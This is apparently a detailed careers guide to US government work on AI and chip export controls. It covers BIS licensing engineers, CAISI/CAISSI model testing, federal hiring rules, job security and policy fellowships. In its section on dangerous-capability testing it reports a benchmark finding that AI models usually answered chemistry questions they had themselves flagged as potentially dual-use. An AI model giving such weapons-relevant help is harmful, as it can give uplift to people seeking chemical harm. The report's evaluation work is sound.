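# Careers for engineers and scientists in US government AI and export-control policy, and how their impact compares

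## What government work on AI and export controls is there for technical people?

Engineers and scientists take part in US government decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) through several kinds of jobs. Some review applications to export advanced chips. Others test AI models for dangerous abilities, draft bills for Congress, advise White House offices or run computing facilities at national laboratories. They get these jobs through ordinary federal hiring, fixed-term fellowships, congressional offices and think tanks, and they commonly move between government and outside research organizations.

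It is hard to tell how much good such a job does, and the evidence varies in strength. A few researchers have measured effects, for instance by comparing officials or programmes. Journalists, auditors and former staff have reported individual cases. Career advisers offer judgements based on experience and interviews rather than measurement.

### Export controls

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology abroad. It usually requires a company to get a license before shipping a listed item to a listed destination. The government can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, oversees the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the government restricts only a small percentage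 of US technology exports to China.

AI chips fall inside that small percentage because the same hardware has very different uses. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists AI, medical devices and weapons among the uses of advanced semiconductors. Developers need large numbers of these chips to build and run the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to keep companies headquartered in China from getting the computing power for such models, civilian or military. Chips are also more practical to control than algorithms, because someone has to manufacture, sell and ship them, whereas code can cross a border in seconds.

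However, a Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting time on them in a data centre in a third country. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule against this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Somebody in government had to decide what "a large amount" means and how to count it across linked data centres, and agencies want engineers for questions like these.

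### Testing AI models for dangerous abilities

Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities by measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person to do things they could not do without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent test of this type, DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with the federal government. It has 600 chemistry questions, selected by experts, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. Scale's research lead gave the example of a procedure for synthesising a protein, which can lead to a useful material or a harmful one.

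Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale also checked whether models hold back on questions with high risk and little benefit, and found no such pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

A score like this is indirect evidence of uplift, because correct answers to chemistry questions may not bring a novice closer to a working weapon. To measure uplift directly, evaluators would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. A public test also loses its value quickly because models learn the questions, so Scale kept the DualChem questions private. Designing a test that avoids both problems is more a scientific job than a policy one.

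Scale's government partner was the federal centre for testing advanced models, which sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after a presidential order of 29 September, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents. Most of the work that NIST lists for the centre still carries the name CAISI.

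### How the field grew

During President Trump's first term, US chip policy mainly meant blacklisting particular Chinese companies such as Huawei, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. That changed on 7 October 2022, when BIS introduced rules on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, and blacklisted more Chinese organisations, according to *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) from WITA, a Washington trade association. Like a blacklist, a control on a whole category of chip needs investigators who can identify companies. It also needs people who can define the category and redefine it when manufacturers design a product that falls just outside. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the rules to high-bandwidth memory, a component that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export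 Controls* calls critical for AI.

In January 2025, in the final days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips. In May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but most of the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed it. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure during that time which parts still applied.

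Government testing of AI models started a year after the chip controls. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in autumn 2023, alongside an executive order on AI, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, according to the online reference EA Crux Project. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute was kept and renamed. According to SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, it is now meant to be industry's main point of contact in government, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones.

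In 2026 the security agencies gained a larger role in AI policy. An executive order in June called for a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government early access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration completed the voluntary scheme in August but had not released it by September.

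Two events in the autumn suggest that departments other than Commerce also shape AI policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the director of national intelligence would head a new group on AI that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. When BIS announced its November rule on remote access, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An engineer who joins Commerce to shape chip policy may therefore find that other departments have shaped a given rule. One rule does not establish how BIS usually works, but it is a reason to look at who has authority over a rule as well as which agency issues it.

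### The employers and their powers

80,000 Hours distinguishes formal powers, such as the authority to refuse a licence or spend money, from informal ones, such as the ability to set an agenda or persuade people with formal powers. The employers differ a good deal in how much of each they have.

In the Commerce Department, BIS has the strongest powers in the field because it writes export rules, grants or refuses licences and acts against violators. NIST develops measurement methods and standards but cannot force companies to follow them. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* has CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers and gives it no power to stop a release. CAISI also has a coordinating role, chairing a task force on AI and national security whose members include the Energy Department, the Pentagon and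 the NSA, according to slides NIST (2026) presented in March.

The White House is small, with about 2,000 staff to oversee an executive branch of around three million people. Three of its offices matter most here:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology, AI included.
- The Office of Management and Budget oversees the agencies' budgets and regulations, and so can hold up a programme or a rule.
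- The National Security Council coordinates security policy among departments that often disagree.

None of them can make law. Their influence comes from speaking for the president.

Only Congress can pass federal laws. It also sets the federal budget of roughly $6 trillion a year and can hold officials to account in hearings. But it is slow, because bills rarely pass on their own and most changes have to be added to a large annual bill on spending or defence.

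The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers, so its power comes more from machines and research money than from rules. In November 2025 President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) described the programme as an effort to work with companies and universities to turn government data into discoveries. CFOtech US reported that all 17 national laboratories would take part.

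Contractors outside government, of which the research organisation RAND is the best known, do analysis and testing for agencies. They have no formal powers, and the agencies make the decisions. Some contractors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies that work mainly for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint such centres as independent assessors of AI models, partly because their agreements restrict outside work and the centres do not depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

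### Five kinds of job

Two people at neighbouring desks may have quite different rights and prospects, depending on who hired them.

| Job | Who hires | How long they stay | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | The agency, generally through a public opening | Often many years, through changes of administration | How to carry out policy, within the limits that superiors and the law set |
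| Political appointee | The president's administration | At most until the administration ends, often less | An agency's priorities and direction |
| Congressional staff | A member of Congress or a committee | As long as the member or committee keeps them | Nothing formally; they draft bills and advise, and members vote |
| Fellow | A fellowship programme, usually with the host office; an outside body often pays | A fixed term | Only what the host office delegates |
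| Contractor | A company or research centre with government work | As long as the employer has work for them | Nothing on the government's behalf; they analyse, test and recommend |

A single institution can employ people from more than one of these categories. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about a tenth of White House staff are political appointees. Most of the rest are civil servants, who must still advance the policies of whichever president they serve. In Congress, personal staff work for one member and cover everything from constituents' letters to a handful of policy areas, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting.

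The last column of the table shows only formal authority, but people can have influence without it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that decision makers defer to agency experts and congressional aides so often that even fairly junior people can make a large difference. It also rates political appointees' jobs as generally more influential than civil servants', though appointees become associated with a party and serve for a short time. These claims are plausible, but they are advisers' judgements.

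### Career capital and counterfactual impact

People comparing these jobs often consider career capital, which means the skills, knowledge, contacts, credentials and reputation that make a person more effective in later jobs. An intern who spends much of the day answering telephones in a congressional office has next to no influence on AI policy, but she may learn how a bill moves through Congress and meet people who later hire her. 80,000 Hours recommends that most beginners prioritize building career capital over working on AI immediately.

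Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had someone else, or nobody, held the job. Suppose two engineers compete for one job at BIS reviewing applications to export chips. The one who is hired catches ten applications in a year that conceal a military buyer. If the other candidate would have caught the same ten, her counterfactual impact on those applications is zero. If the other candidate would have caught only seven, it is three. If BIS would otherwise have left the job unfilled, it is ten.

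A full estimate of the engineer's impact must also account for the good the rejected candidate may do in another job, and for whatever the engineer would have done instead. She leaves with a year's knowledge of how licensing works and contacts in other departments, so a post with no counterfactual impact of its own can still increase what she achieves in the next one. Nobody can observe what the rejected candidate would have done at BIS, so any estimate of a single post's impact depends on a guess about how scarce good applicants are, and that scarcity varies from one agency to another.

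## How do engineers and scientists get hired by a federal agency?

Federal agencies advertise most technical jobs on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website. Their hiring rules are very different from a private company's, and a strong engineer can fail at a stage that has little to do with engineering.

### From vacancy notice to first day

A vacancy notice lists the duties, the pay, the experience an applicant needs and who may apply. Most federal jobs belong to the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. An engineer who reviews export applications for sensors and lasers at the Bureau of Industry and Security can start at GS-11, earning $85,447 a year. The agency's most senior engineers are at GS-15.

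Eligibility rules can exclude applicants from outside government. BIS's *Computer Engineer (Cybersecurity) Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised two posts for experts in fields such as advanced computers and encryption, close to the subject of the AI chip controls. But only "status candidates" could apply, which broadly means people who hold or have held a permanent civil-service job. Notices can also close quickly. BIS's *General Engineer* (2026), for a GS-15 post, opened on 12 March and closed a week later.

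Applicants must then show "specialised experience", usually one year of relevant work at the level of the next grade down. In its notice for a GS-15 engineer, the Department of Commerce accepts experience from outside government and counts unpaid work. Human resources staff check the résumé for this experience before the hiring manager sees the application, so they may reject an engineer who has done the right work but describes it in terms they do not recognise.

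The résumé may be no longer than two pages. CAISI tells applicants that it will ignore anything after the second page, so it may not consider most of the publications listed in a long academic CV. It also tells them that it gives credit for experience only if they state the dates and hours worked.

The application also includes four essay questions. CAISI makes them optional and does not score the answers, but applicants must certify that they wrote them without help from a consultant or an AI model. One of the questions, which the administration introduced in 2025, is how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Unions have asked a federal court to stop agencies from using the questions. Wagner (2026) reported in June, in *Unions urge court to force ruling in 'loyalty question' lawsuit*, that the judge had still not ruled three months after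 the hearing.

Some agencies add an online assessment. BIS tells candidates to set aside at least three hours for it, and those who receive the link after the notice closes have 48 hours to finish. The test covers reasoning, decision making and teamwork as well as technical competence, and BIS rejects anyone who scores below a fixed mark. In most cases the government reuses the answers for a year, so a poor result can also hurt an applicant's chances at other vacancies that use the same test.

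The agency refers the remaining candidates to a selecting official, usually the manager with the vacancy, who chooses among them. The agency then makes a tentative offer, and investigators check the candidate's background. At BIS, this check may cover her finances, criminal record and drug use. She starts only after the agency confirms the offer. In the early 2020s, federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post, while the official target was 80. Jobs that need a high-level clearance can take much longer to fill.

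### What direct-hire authority removes

In ordinary federal hiring, the agency rates the qualified applicants, and the hiring manager must choose from the highest-rated group, in which military veterans have priority. When candidates are scarce, direct-hire authority lets an agency skip this stage. CAISI sends the hiring manager every applicant who meets the minimum requirements, with no ranking and no preference for veterans. A manager who has read a candidate's published work on AI evaluation can therefore choose that candidate even if a general scoring system would have ranked her tenth.

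The agency still has to publish a notice, apply the experience test and investigate the person it selects. BIS keeps its online assessment for direct-hire posts. Federal employees who lost their jobs in a reorganisation also keep their right to priority if the agency rates them well qualified, which at CAISI means a score of at least 85.

CAISI justifies its use of the authority by citing a "severe shortage of candidates" at NIST for the occupations concerned. Such a shortage would raise a new employee's counterfactual impact, but the finding covers whole occupations and does not show how many good people applied for a particular job. An agency can also lack both candidates and the money to hire them.

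### CAISI's Member of Technical Staff

CAISI advertised for a Member of Technical Staff on its Frontier Assessment team in February 2026. The new hire would design and run tests of American and foreign AI systems, including tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in areas relevant to national security. They would also build the software for those tests, explain the results to officials, track the progress and spread of AI, and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

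The pay range in NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) was $121,785 to $197,200, and applications were open from 3 to 23 February. CAISI has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, and staff work in person. The job is a term appointment, which CAISI can extend up to four years without a new competition.

NIST uses its own pay bands instead of the General Schedule, and CAISI offered the job at two levels. The lower level required a year of work equivalent to GS-12 that showed a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering and included AI research or building software. The higher level required a year of work equivalent to GS-14, with experience designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams. Education could not replace the required experience at either level, so an engineer without a degree could qualify, but a new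 PhD graduate would have to present her doctoral research as experience.

Standards can be higher for specialists. For a post evaluating AI models used in biology, CAISI gave "numerous relevant scientific publications" as an example of suitable experience at the lower level. Its examples for the higher level included having created a widely used benchmark or model. Few people meet that description, and those who do can generally find better-paid work.

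These openings did not last. In December 2025 CAISI was inviting engineers, biologists and cyber experts to register their interest, and promised several ways to get involved. By 30 September 2026 the centre had been renamed CAISSI, and its careers page listed all six of its teams as not hiring: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. The centre's budget also leaves little room for growth. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, enough for about 50 salaries at the top of the pay range if the centre spent nothing on benefits, computing or offices.

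### How an engineering job at BIS compares

BIS often uses the job title "engineer" when it hires licensing officers, who review applications to export controlled items. Its GS-15 notice lists duties that include analysing licence applications, deciding which controls apply to a product and developing regulatory policy. The engineer also gives technical advice to committees where several agencies or governments settle disputes over exports.

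| | CAISI, Member of Technical Staff | BIS, General Engineer (GS-15) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in early 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | $169,279–$197,200 |
| Degree | Does not count | Engineering degree, or one of several listed equivalents |
| Experience | One year of machine learning or software work at the right level | One year at GS-14 level, including work on export licences and product classification |
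| Online assessment | None listed | Yes, with a pass mark |
| Security clearance | None listed | Top Secret, with access to sensitive intelligence |

The degree rule at BIS can be hard for people from AI to meet. Someone with a computer science degree can qualify as a general engineer, but may also need either a year of professional work under an engineer's supervision or 60 semester hours of science, mathematics and engineering courses, including specified subjects. A machine learning researcher who has spent her career writing software may have neither.

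The experience rule is stricter still. BIS requires a GS-15 candidate to have assessed technology for export-control or similar regulatory decisions and to have worked with licence applications. Even an expert chip designer would struggle to meet this rule if she had never dealt with export rules. Someone who has handled export compliance at a chip company has a better chance. Starting at a lower grade is more realistic for most outsiders, who can then gain the experience that senior posts require.

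BIS jobs generally last longer. BIS's *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC* (2026) offered permanent GS-14 posts, open to the public and paying $143,913 to $187,093. BIS has also used a single direct-hire notice to fill several engineering posts in two of its offices, one for national security controls and one for nonproliferation and foreign policy controls. A candidate can therefore be considered for more than one job with one application.

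### Other ways in

Term appointments such as CAISI's are common at NIST, but conditions vary by notice. In another notice, NIST allowed extensions up to six years and possible conversion to a permanent post without a new competition. The conversion clause is worth looking for, because a term employee without it has to compete again to stay.

Federal agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some other non-profits can lend employees for up to two years, and the parties can extend the loan by another two. The agency and the employer agree on who pays the salary. The employee has a job to return to, and the agency does not have to hold a public competition for the position. Companies cannot lend staff under the act, so an engineer at an AI developer would normally have to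 resign and apply for a federal job.

NIST also hosts guest researchers, or associates, who work alongside its staff without becoming federal employees. One associate position, on materials databases, offered a renewable one-year term at $110,000 to $135,000. NIST preferred US citizens for it but did not exclude others, and noted that citizens in such positions might later seek federal employment. CAISI's Applied Systems team takes part in a similar program, the National Academies' research associateships, which has application rounds in February and August. The careers page still listed this route in September, when the team had no ordinary vacancies.

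The programmes that bring technologists into government for a few years changed a lot in 2025. In January President Trump renamed the US Digital Service, a White House team that repaired government software, as the US DOGE Service. In March the administration closed 18F, a software consultancy inside the government. In December the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, announced the US Tech Force, a plan to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years. All three are mainly for building and modernising the government's own technology. An engineer could learn how an agency works and meet people who make AI policy, but would be unlikely to write an export rule or test a frontier model.

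### Citizenship, clearances and pay

Both CAISI and BIS require their employees to be US citizens. This excludes many people with the right skills, since much of the AI research workforce in the United States comes from abroad. A permanent resident can work on the same questions at a university or think tank, but must become a citizen before joining either agency.

The clearance for the GS-15 post at BIS gives access to "sensitive compartmented information", meaning intelligence that agencies restrict to avoid revealing how they obtained it. The selected candidate cannot start until the clearance investigation is complete, so she may have only a tentative offer for months and would be unwise to resign from her current job in the meantime.

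CAISI and BIS also require staff to disclose their financial interests. CAISI's employees file a confidential report within 30 days of starting and every year after. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their finances, so an engineer who owns shares in an AI developer may have to sell them or stay out of decisions about that company.

The two agencies pay about the same for work at the same level. CAISI's range starts at the bottom of GS-13 in Washington and ends at $197,200, the same maximum as GS-15 at BIS, because a legal cap applies to both. The cap was $195,200 the year before, when CAISI (2025) advertised another post in Washington or San Francisco with that maximum. But CAISI has more freedom to offer a relatively young engineer a high salary, since one notice covers a range that BIS divides among three grades.

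Federal agencies cannot match the pay at leading AI companies, where an experienced research engineer's salary and shares together often come to more than double the federal maximum. The gap is smaller for academic scientists, who may earn more at CAISI than at a university. Federal pay is therefore likely to deter some applicants, especially those who have worked on the newest models at these companies.

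### How secure are these jobs?

People used to accept lower federal pay partly because the jobs were secure. That security has weakened since January 2025, and how much remains depends on the type of post.

New employees have the least protection because they normally serve a probationary or trial period, during which an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. CAISI may require a trial year, after which the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs as well as her performance, so good work does not guarantee that she stays. In the NIST notice that allowed extensions up to six years, the trial period lasted the whole appointment.

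Soon after President Trump took office in 2025, the government dismissed about 25,000 probationary workers. A federal district court found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had wrongfully fired them, and the government appealed. According to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck': Feds Defend Layoffs At 9th Circ*, government lawyers argued that OPM had acted within its authority and that the district court had no jurisdiction. A scientist who joins an agency shortly before a change of administration could lose her job in the same way, however valuable she is to the agency.

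Senior staff also risk losing much of their protection against dismissal. In February 2026 OPM completed the rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career posts that influence policy, and on 3 June the president signed an order moving about 8,000 employees into it. Those employees keep their jobs, but McKenzie's *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (2026) reports that they can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears such cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that their rights to notice also differ from those of other civil servants.

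Defense One (2026) reported that complaints from whistleblowers in the new category now go to their own agency's general counsel, not to the independent Office of Special Counsel as before. A senior scientist who believed her agency had buried an alarming test result would have to complain to that agency's lawyers.

The government argues that an elected president cannot carry out his programme if he cannot remove officials who perform badly. The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. OPM gave a similar reason in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026). These figures measure what supervisors believe, which may be wrong,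 but a supervisor who expects to fail may never try, so the belief can itself keep poor performers in their jobs. The White House order also requires agencies to fill these posts on merit, not political affiliation, and to set aside a separate pool of bonuses for the staff who hold them.

Critics reply that officials who are easy to fire will be reluctant to give unwelcome advice. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) points out that the president's original order of January 2025 allowed agencies to remove employees who failed to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, notes that officials can be fired for "subversion of presidential directives". An administration could read such phrases broadly enough to cover an engineer who keeps objecting to a chip sale. Bednar, a law professor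 who has long opposed the policy, also argues that the government took away a legal right without a hearing, and that OPM ignored or misrepresented many of the objections it received. About 94% of the more than 40,000 public comments opposed the rule.

Few junior engineers are likely to hold one of the 8,000 transferred positions, since 97% are at GS-15 or above, according to OPM's director. The Commerce Department, which contains BIS and NIST, is among the five departments with the most transferred positions, and Bednar found that the list includes scientific jobs, such as epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A GS-15 engineer who develops regulatory policy at BIS has the kind of duties that the category describes. But the order lists individual positions, so an agency may transfer one engineer's post and not another's with the same title. A candidate for a senior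 job can ask whether its position number is on the list.

The category could still grow or disappear. OPM originally expected to transfer about 50,000 employees. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tightens Grip on Federal Workers Even in Scaled-Back Form*, a senior official told reporters in June that there were no plans to add more. A former Biden adviser, however, called the 8,000 a "starting place". Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior managers because their transfers are the easiest to defend in court. Several lawsuits by unions and watchdog organisations against the policy were under way in June. On 8 June, *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026) gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order.

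The administration has also dismissed some civil servants without following civil-service law, relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. This broader claim of power could affect civil servants in any category. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, reported in October that District Judge Jesse Furman had rejected the argument. In Furman's view, accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". In December another judge allowed a former immigration judge to proceed with a case against a similar dismissal (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts side with the president, a permanent post at BIS could offer little more legal protection than one in Schedule Policy/Career.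 If they side with the two employees, an engineer who has finished probation and whose position is not on the list would keep most of the traditional protections, though an engineer on a term appointment at CAISI would still have to find another job when the term ended.

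## What do policy fellowships offer, and what have they achieved?

A policy fellowship places someone new to policy in a government office or think tank for a fixed term, usually a year or two. Fellows avoid much of the ordinary federal hiring process, which *Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a brief from Harvard's People Lab, describes as slow and complicated. The host office gets technical help that it may be unable to recruit or pay for on its own.

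Four programmes are especially relevant to engineers and scientists interested in AI and export controls. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has run the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships since 1973. Horizon places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. TechCongress sends technologists to work in Congress. The Presidential Innovation Fellows work inside federal agencies, mostly on the government's own technology.

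### How a fellowship works

AAAS, Horizon and TechCongress choose their fellows first and then help them find an office. A contractor described the AAAS process in a report on fellows who worked at USAID, the former US foreign aid agency, between 2018 and 2022. Three former fellows score each application. AAAS converts the scores to a common scale and keeps about three candidates for each place. At least four members of a selection committee then rescore them, and committees interview about two for each place.

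TechCongress asks for a résumé without the applicant's name, a technology policy memo and two essays, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Candidates who pass the first review have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one. They don't need government experience, but they must be able to explain technology to people who know little about it.

Fellows and offices then choose each other. Agencies interview AAAS finalists in the spring, and both sides rank their preferences. TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and three more weeks meeting with offices that might take them. TechCongress reports that every fellow has found a place. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, according to the listings website Opportunity Desk (2026).

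Fellows are often employed by an organization other than the office where they work. USAID paid for its AAAS fellows, but a contractor employed them and handled their salaries, benefits and security clearances. In Congress, outside organizations generally pay the fellows. For example, the American Physical Society offers its congressional fellow $88,992 for 2026–27, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. Horizon and TechCongress also pay their own fellows, so a senator's office can get a full-time technologist without spending any of its budget. Presidential Innovation Fellows, by contrast, join the civil service for their year.

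A year on a contractor's payroll does not make a fellow a "status candidate", so she still cannot apply for vacancies restricted to current and former civil servants.

Fellows have no formal authority of their own. At USAID, a permanent employee assigned each fellow's tasks. TechCongress fellows report to a senior aide. Their duties, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, are much like those of other congressional staff and include research, writing legislation and preparing hearings. TechCongress does not require a security clearance, but it warns that committees whose work needs one may be reluctant to take a fellow.

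When the term ends, the fellow has no right to stay. USAID could renew a fellowship for a second year, and some agencies can hire a fellow without a new competition. Members of Congress and committees choose their own staff, so an office with money and a vacancy can hire a fellow it wants to keep.

### How the four programmes compare

All four programmes are running in 2026. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes Horizon's three levels of seniority. The Horizon pay below is for fellows who start in 2027, and the TechCongress stipend for early-career fellows is also for 2027. The TechCongress stipend for senior fellows is for 2026 and comes from TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

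| | AAAS | Horizon | TechCongress | Presidential Innovation Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | PhD or similar, or a master's in engineering and three years' work; US citizens | Junior: under 3 years' work and no PhD. Fellow: 3+ years or a PhD. Senior: 12+ years | Early-career: 2–6 years, counting graduate study. Senior: 8+ years. US citizens and DACA recipients | Experienced technologists |
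| Length | One year, sometimes renewable | One to two years | About 10 months, or 12 for senior fellows, with short extensions | One year |
| Pay per year | $89,000–$116,000 or $99,000–$129,000 (listings differ) | $78,000 junior; $130,000 fellow; $190,000 or more senior | $78,000 early-career; $96,720 senior | Federal salary |
| Placement | Mostly agencies and Congress | Agencies, Congress and think tanks; juniors in think tanks only | Congress | Federal agencies |
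| Cohort | 148 in 2025–26 | 35 in 2026 | 15 in 2026 | 17 in 2026 |
| Running in 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DACA recipients are people brought to the United States as children whom the government has protected from deportation. The lower AAAS pay range comes from TheShareWay's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship* and the higher one from Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*. TheShareWay and Grantable are listings sites, so applicants should check the figure with AAAS.

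An engineer with four years' experience could apply to both Horizon and TechCongress. Horizon would pay her $130,000 a year, while TechCongress would pay $65,000 for ten months. A senior Horizon fellow can earn nearly as much as the maximum salary at CAISI and BIS, which is $197,200. Horizon may therefore attract experienced people who could not afford to join the other programmes.

For someone who wants to work on export controls, the host offices may matter more than the pay. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* for 2026–27 lists NIST, the Defense Department and the Energy Department, among others, but not BIS. GSA, which runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows, placed its 2026 class at ten agencies, none of them BIS.

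Fellowships also place people in Congress. One TechCongress fellow is working on export controls and semiconductor policy for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Another covers AI and semiconductors for the House committee on competition with China.

The AAAS programme shrank by almost half in a year, from 281 fellows in 2024–25 (AAAS, *Program History*) to 148 in 2025–26 (AAAS, *2025 STPF fellowship template media release*, 2026). Of the 148, 102 are in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. The count can change early in the year as fellows wait for clearances, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. AAAS has also started placing a few fellows outside government, in think tanks, companies and non-profits. Six of the 38 fellows in Congress belong to a group recruited for their knowledge of AI.

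The Presidential Innovation Fellows also once had an 11-member class devoted to AI, which supported President Biden's executive order on the subject, according to GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*. GSA's examples of current work are mostly about using technology inside government, such as AI tools that speed up infrastructure permits. The programme resembles the US Tech Force in this respect.

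### Where fellows go afterwards

TechCongress gives the clearest count of what its fellows went on to do. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its report *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of the 35 did so in 2025, and two of those five now handle export controls, one for Senator Cynthia Lummis and the other for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee took on another fellow to work on export controls in 2026.

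TechCongress's broader figures are harder to interpret. It tells applicants that about a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society organisations, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy work. In a job listing, however, it says that over two-thirds stay "in the public sector", and in an article about its alumni it applies the two-thirds figure to "public sector and social impact spaces". These statements are consistent only if think tank jobs count as public sector. One third is therefore the better figure for how many fellows remain in government.

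In a job notice, Horizon reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, not counting the 35 in 2026, and that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service. Two other websites give a figure of more than 90%, but they disagree about what it measures. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a summary on an effective altruism website, gives it as the share of alumni who move into full-time government jobs, while Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts jobs in policy or government, which would include think tanks. Neither gives a sample size or a date for the figure, so Horizon's vaguer statement is safer to rely on.

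The best evidence on AAAS fellows' careers is about individuals. The AAAS announcement for 2025–26 says that many fellows stay in policy, while others go to universities, companies and non-profits. The USAID report says that the agency hired "a number of fellows" as permanent staff. One fellow wrote that the placement led to a more permanent position in the same office, and another that the fellowship made it easier to leave academia. These accounts show that some fellows move into lasting policy jobs, but not how often this happens.

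Sarah Schacht, an outside researcher, was less positive about retention after studying the Presidential Innovation Fellows from 2012 to 2019 and two non-profit programmes, Code for America and FUSE Corps. She concluded that such programmes need to do more to keep their graduates in government jobs, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. Her data predate the growth of AI policy, which created many new jobs, so later fellows may have found it easier to stay.

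### What fellows do while they are there

Fellows may do useful work even if they leave government after a year. David Shorr, a consultant, studied this for TechCongress when the programme was two years old, interviewing ten fellows and seven of their supervisors (*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, 2018). Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had helped with hearings, and only two had worked on bills.

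The fellows were particularly well suited to meetings with lobbyists and other visitors. A company can easily mislead a congressional aide about what its technology can do, but a fellow who has built similar technology is harder to fool. Fellows also became useful fairly quickly. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. But another admitted that he had probably created more work for colleagues at first, because they had to correct his mistakes.

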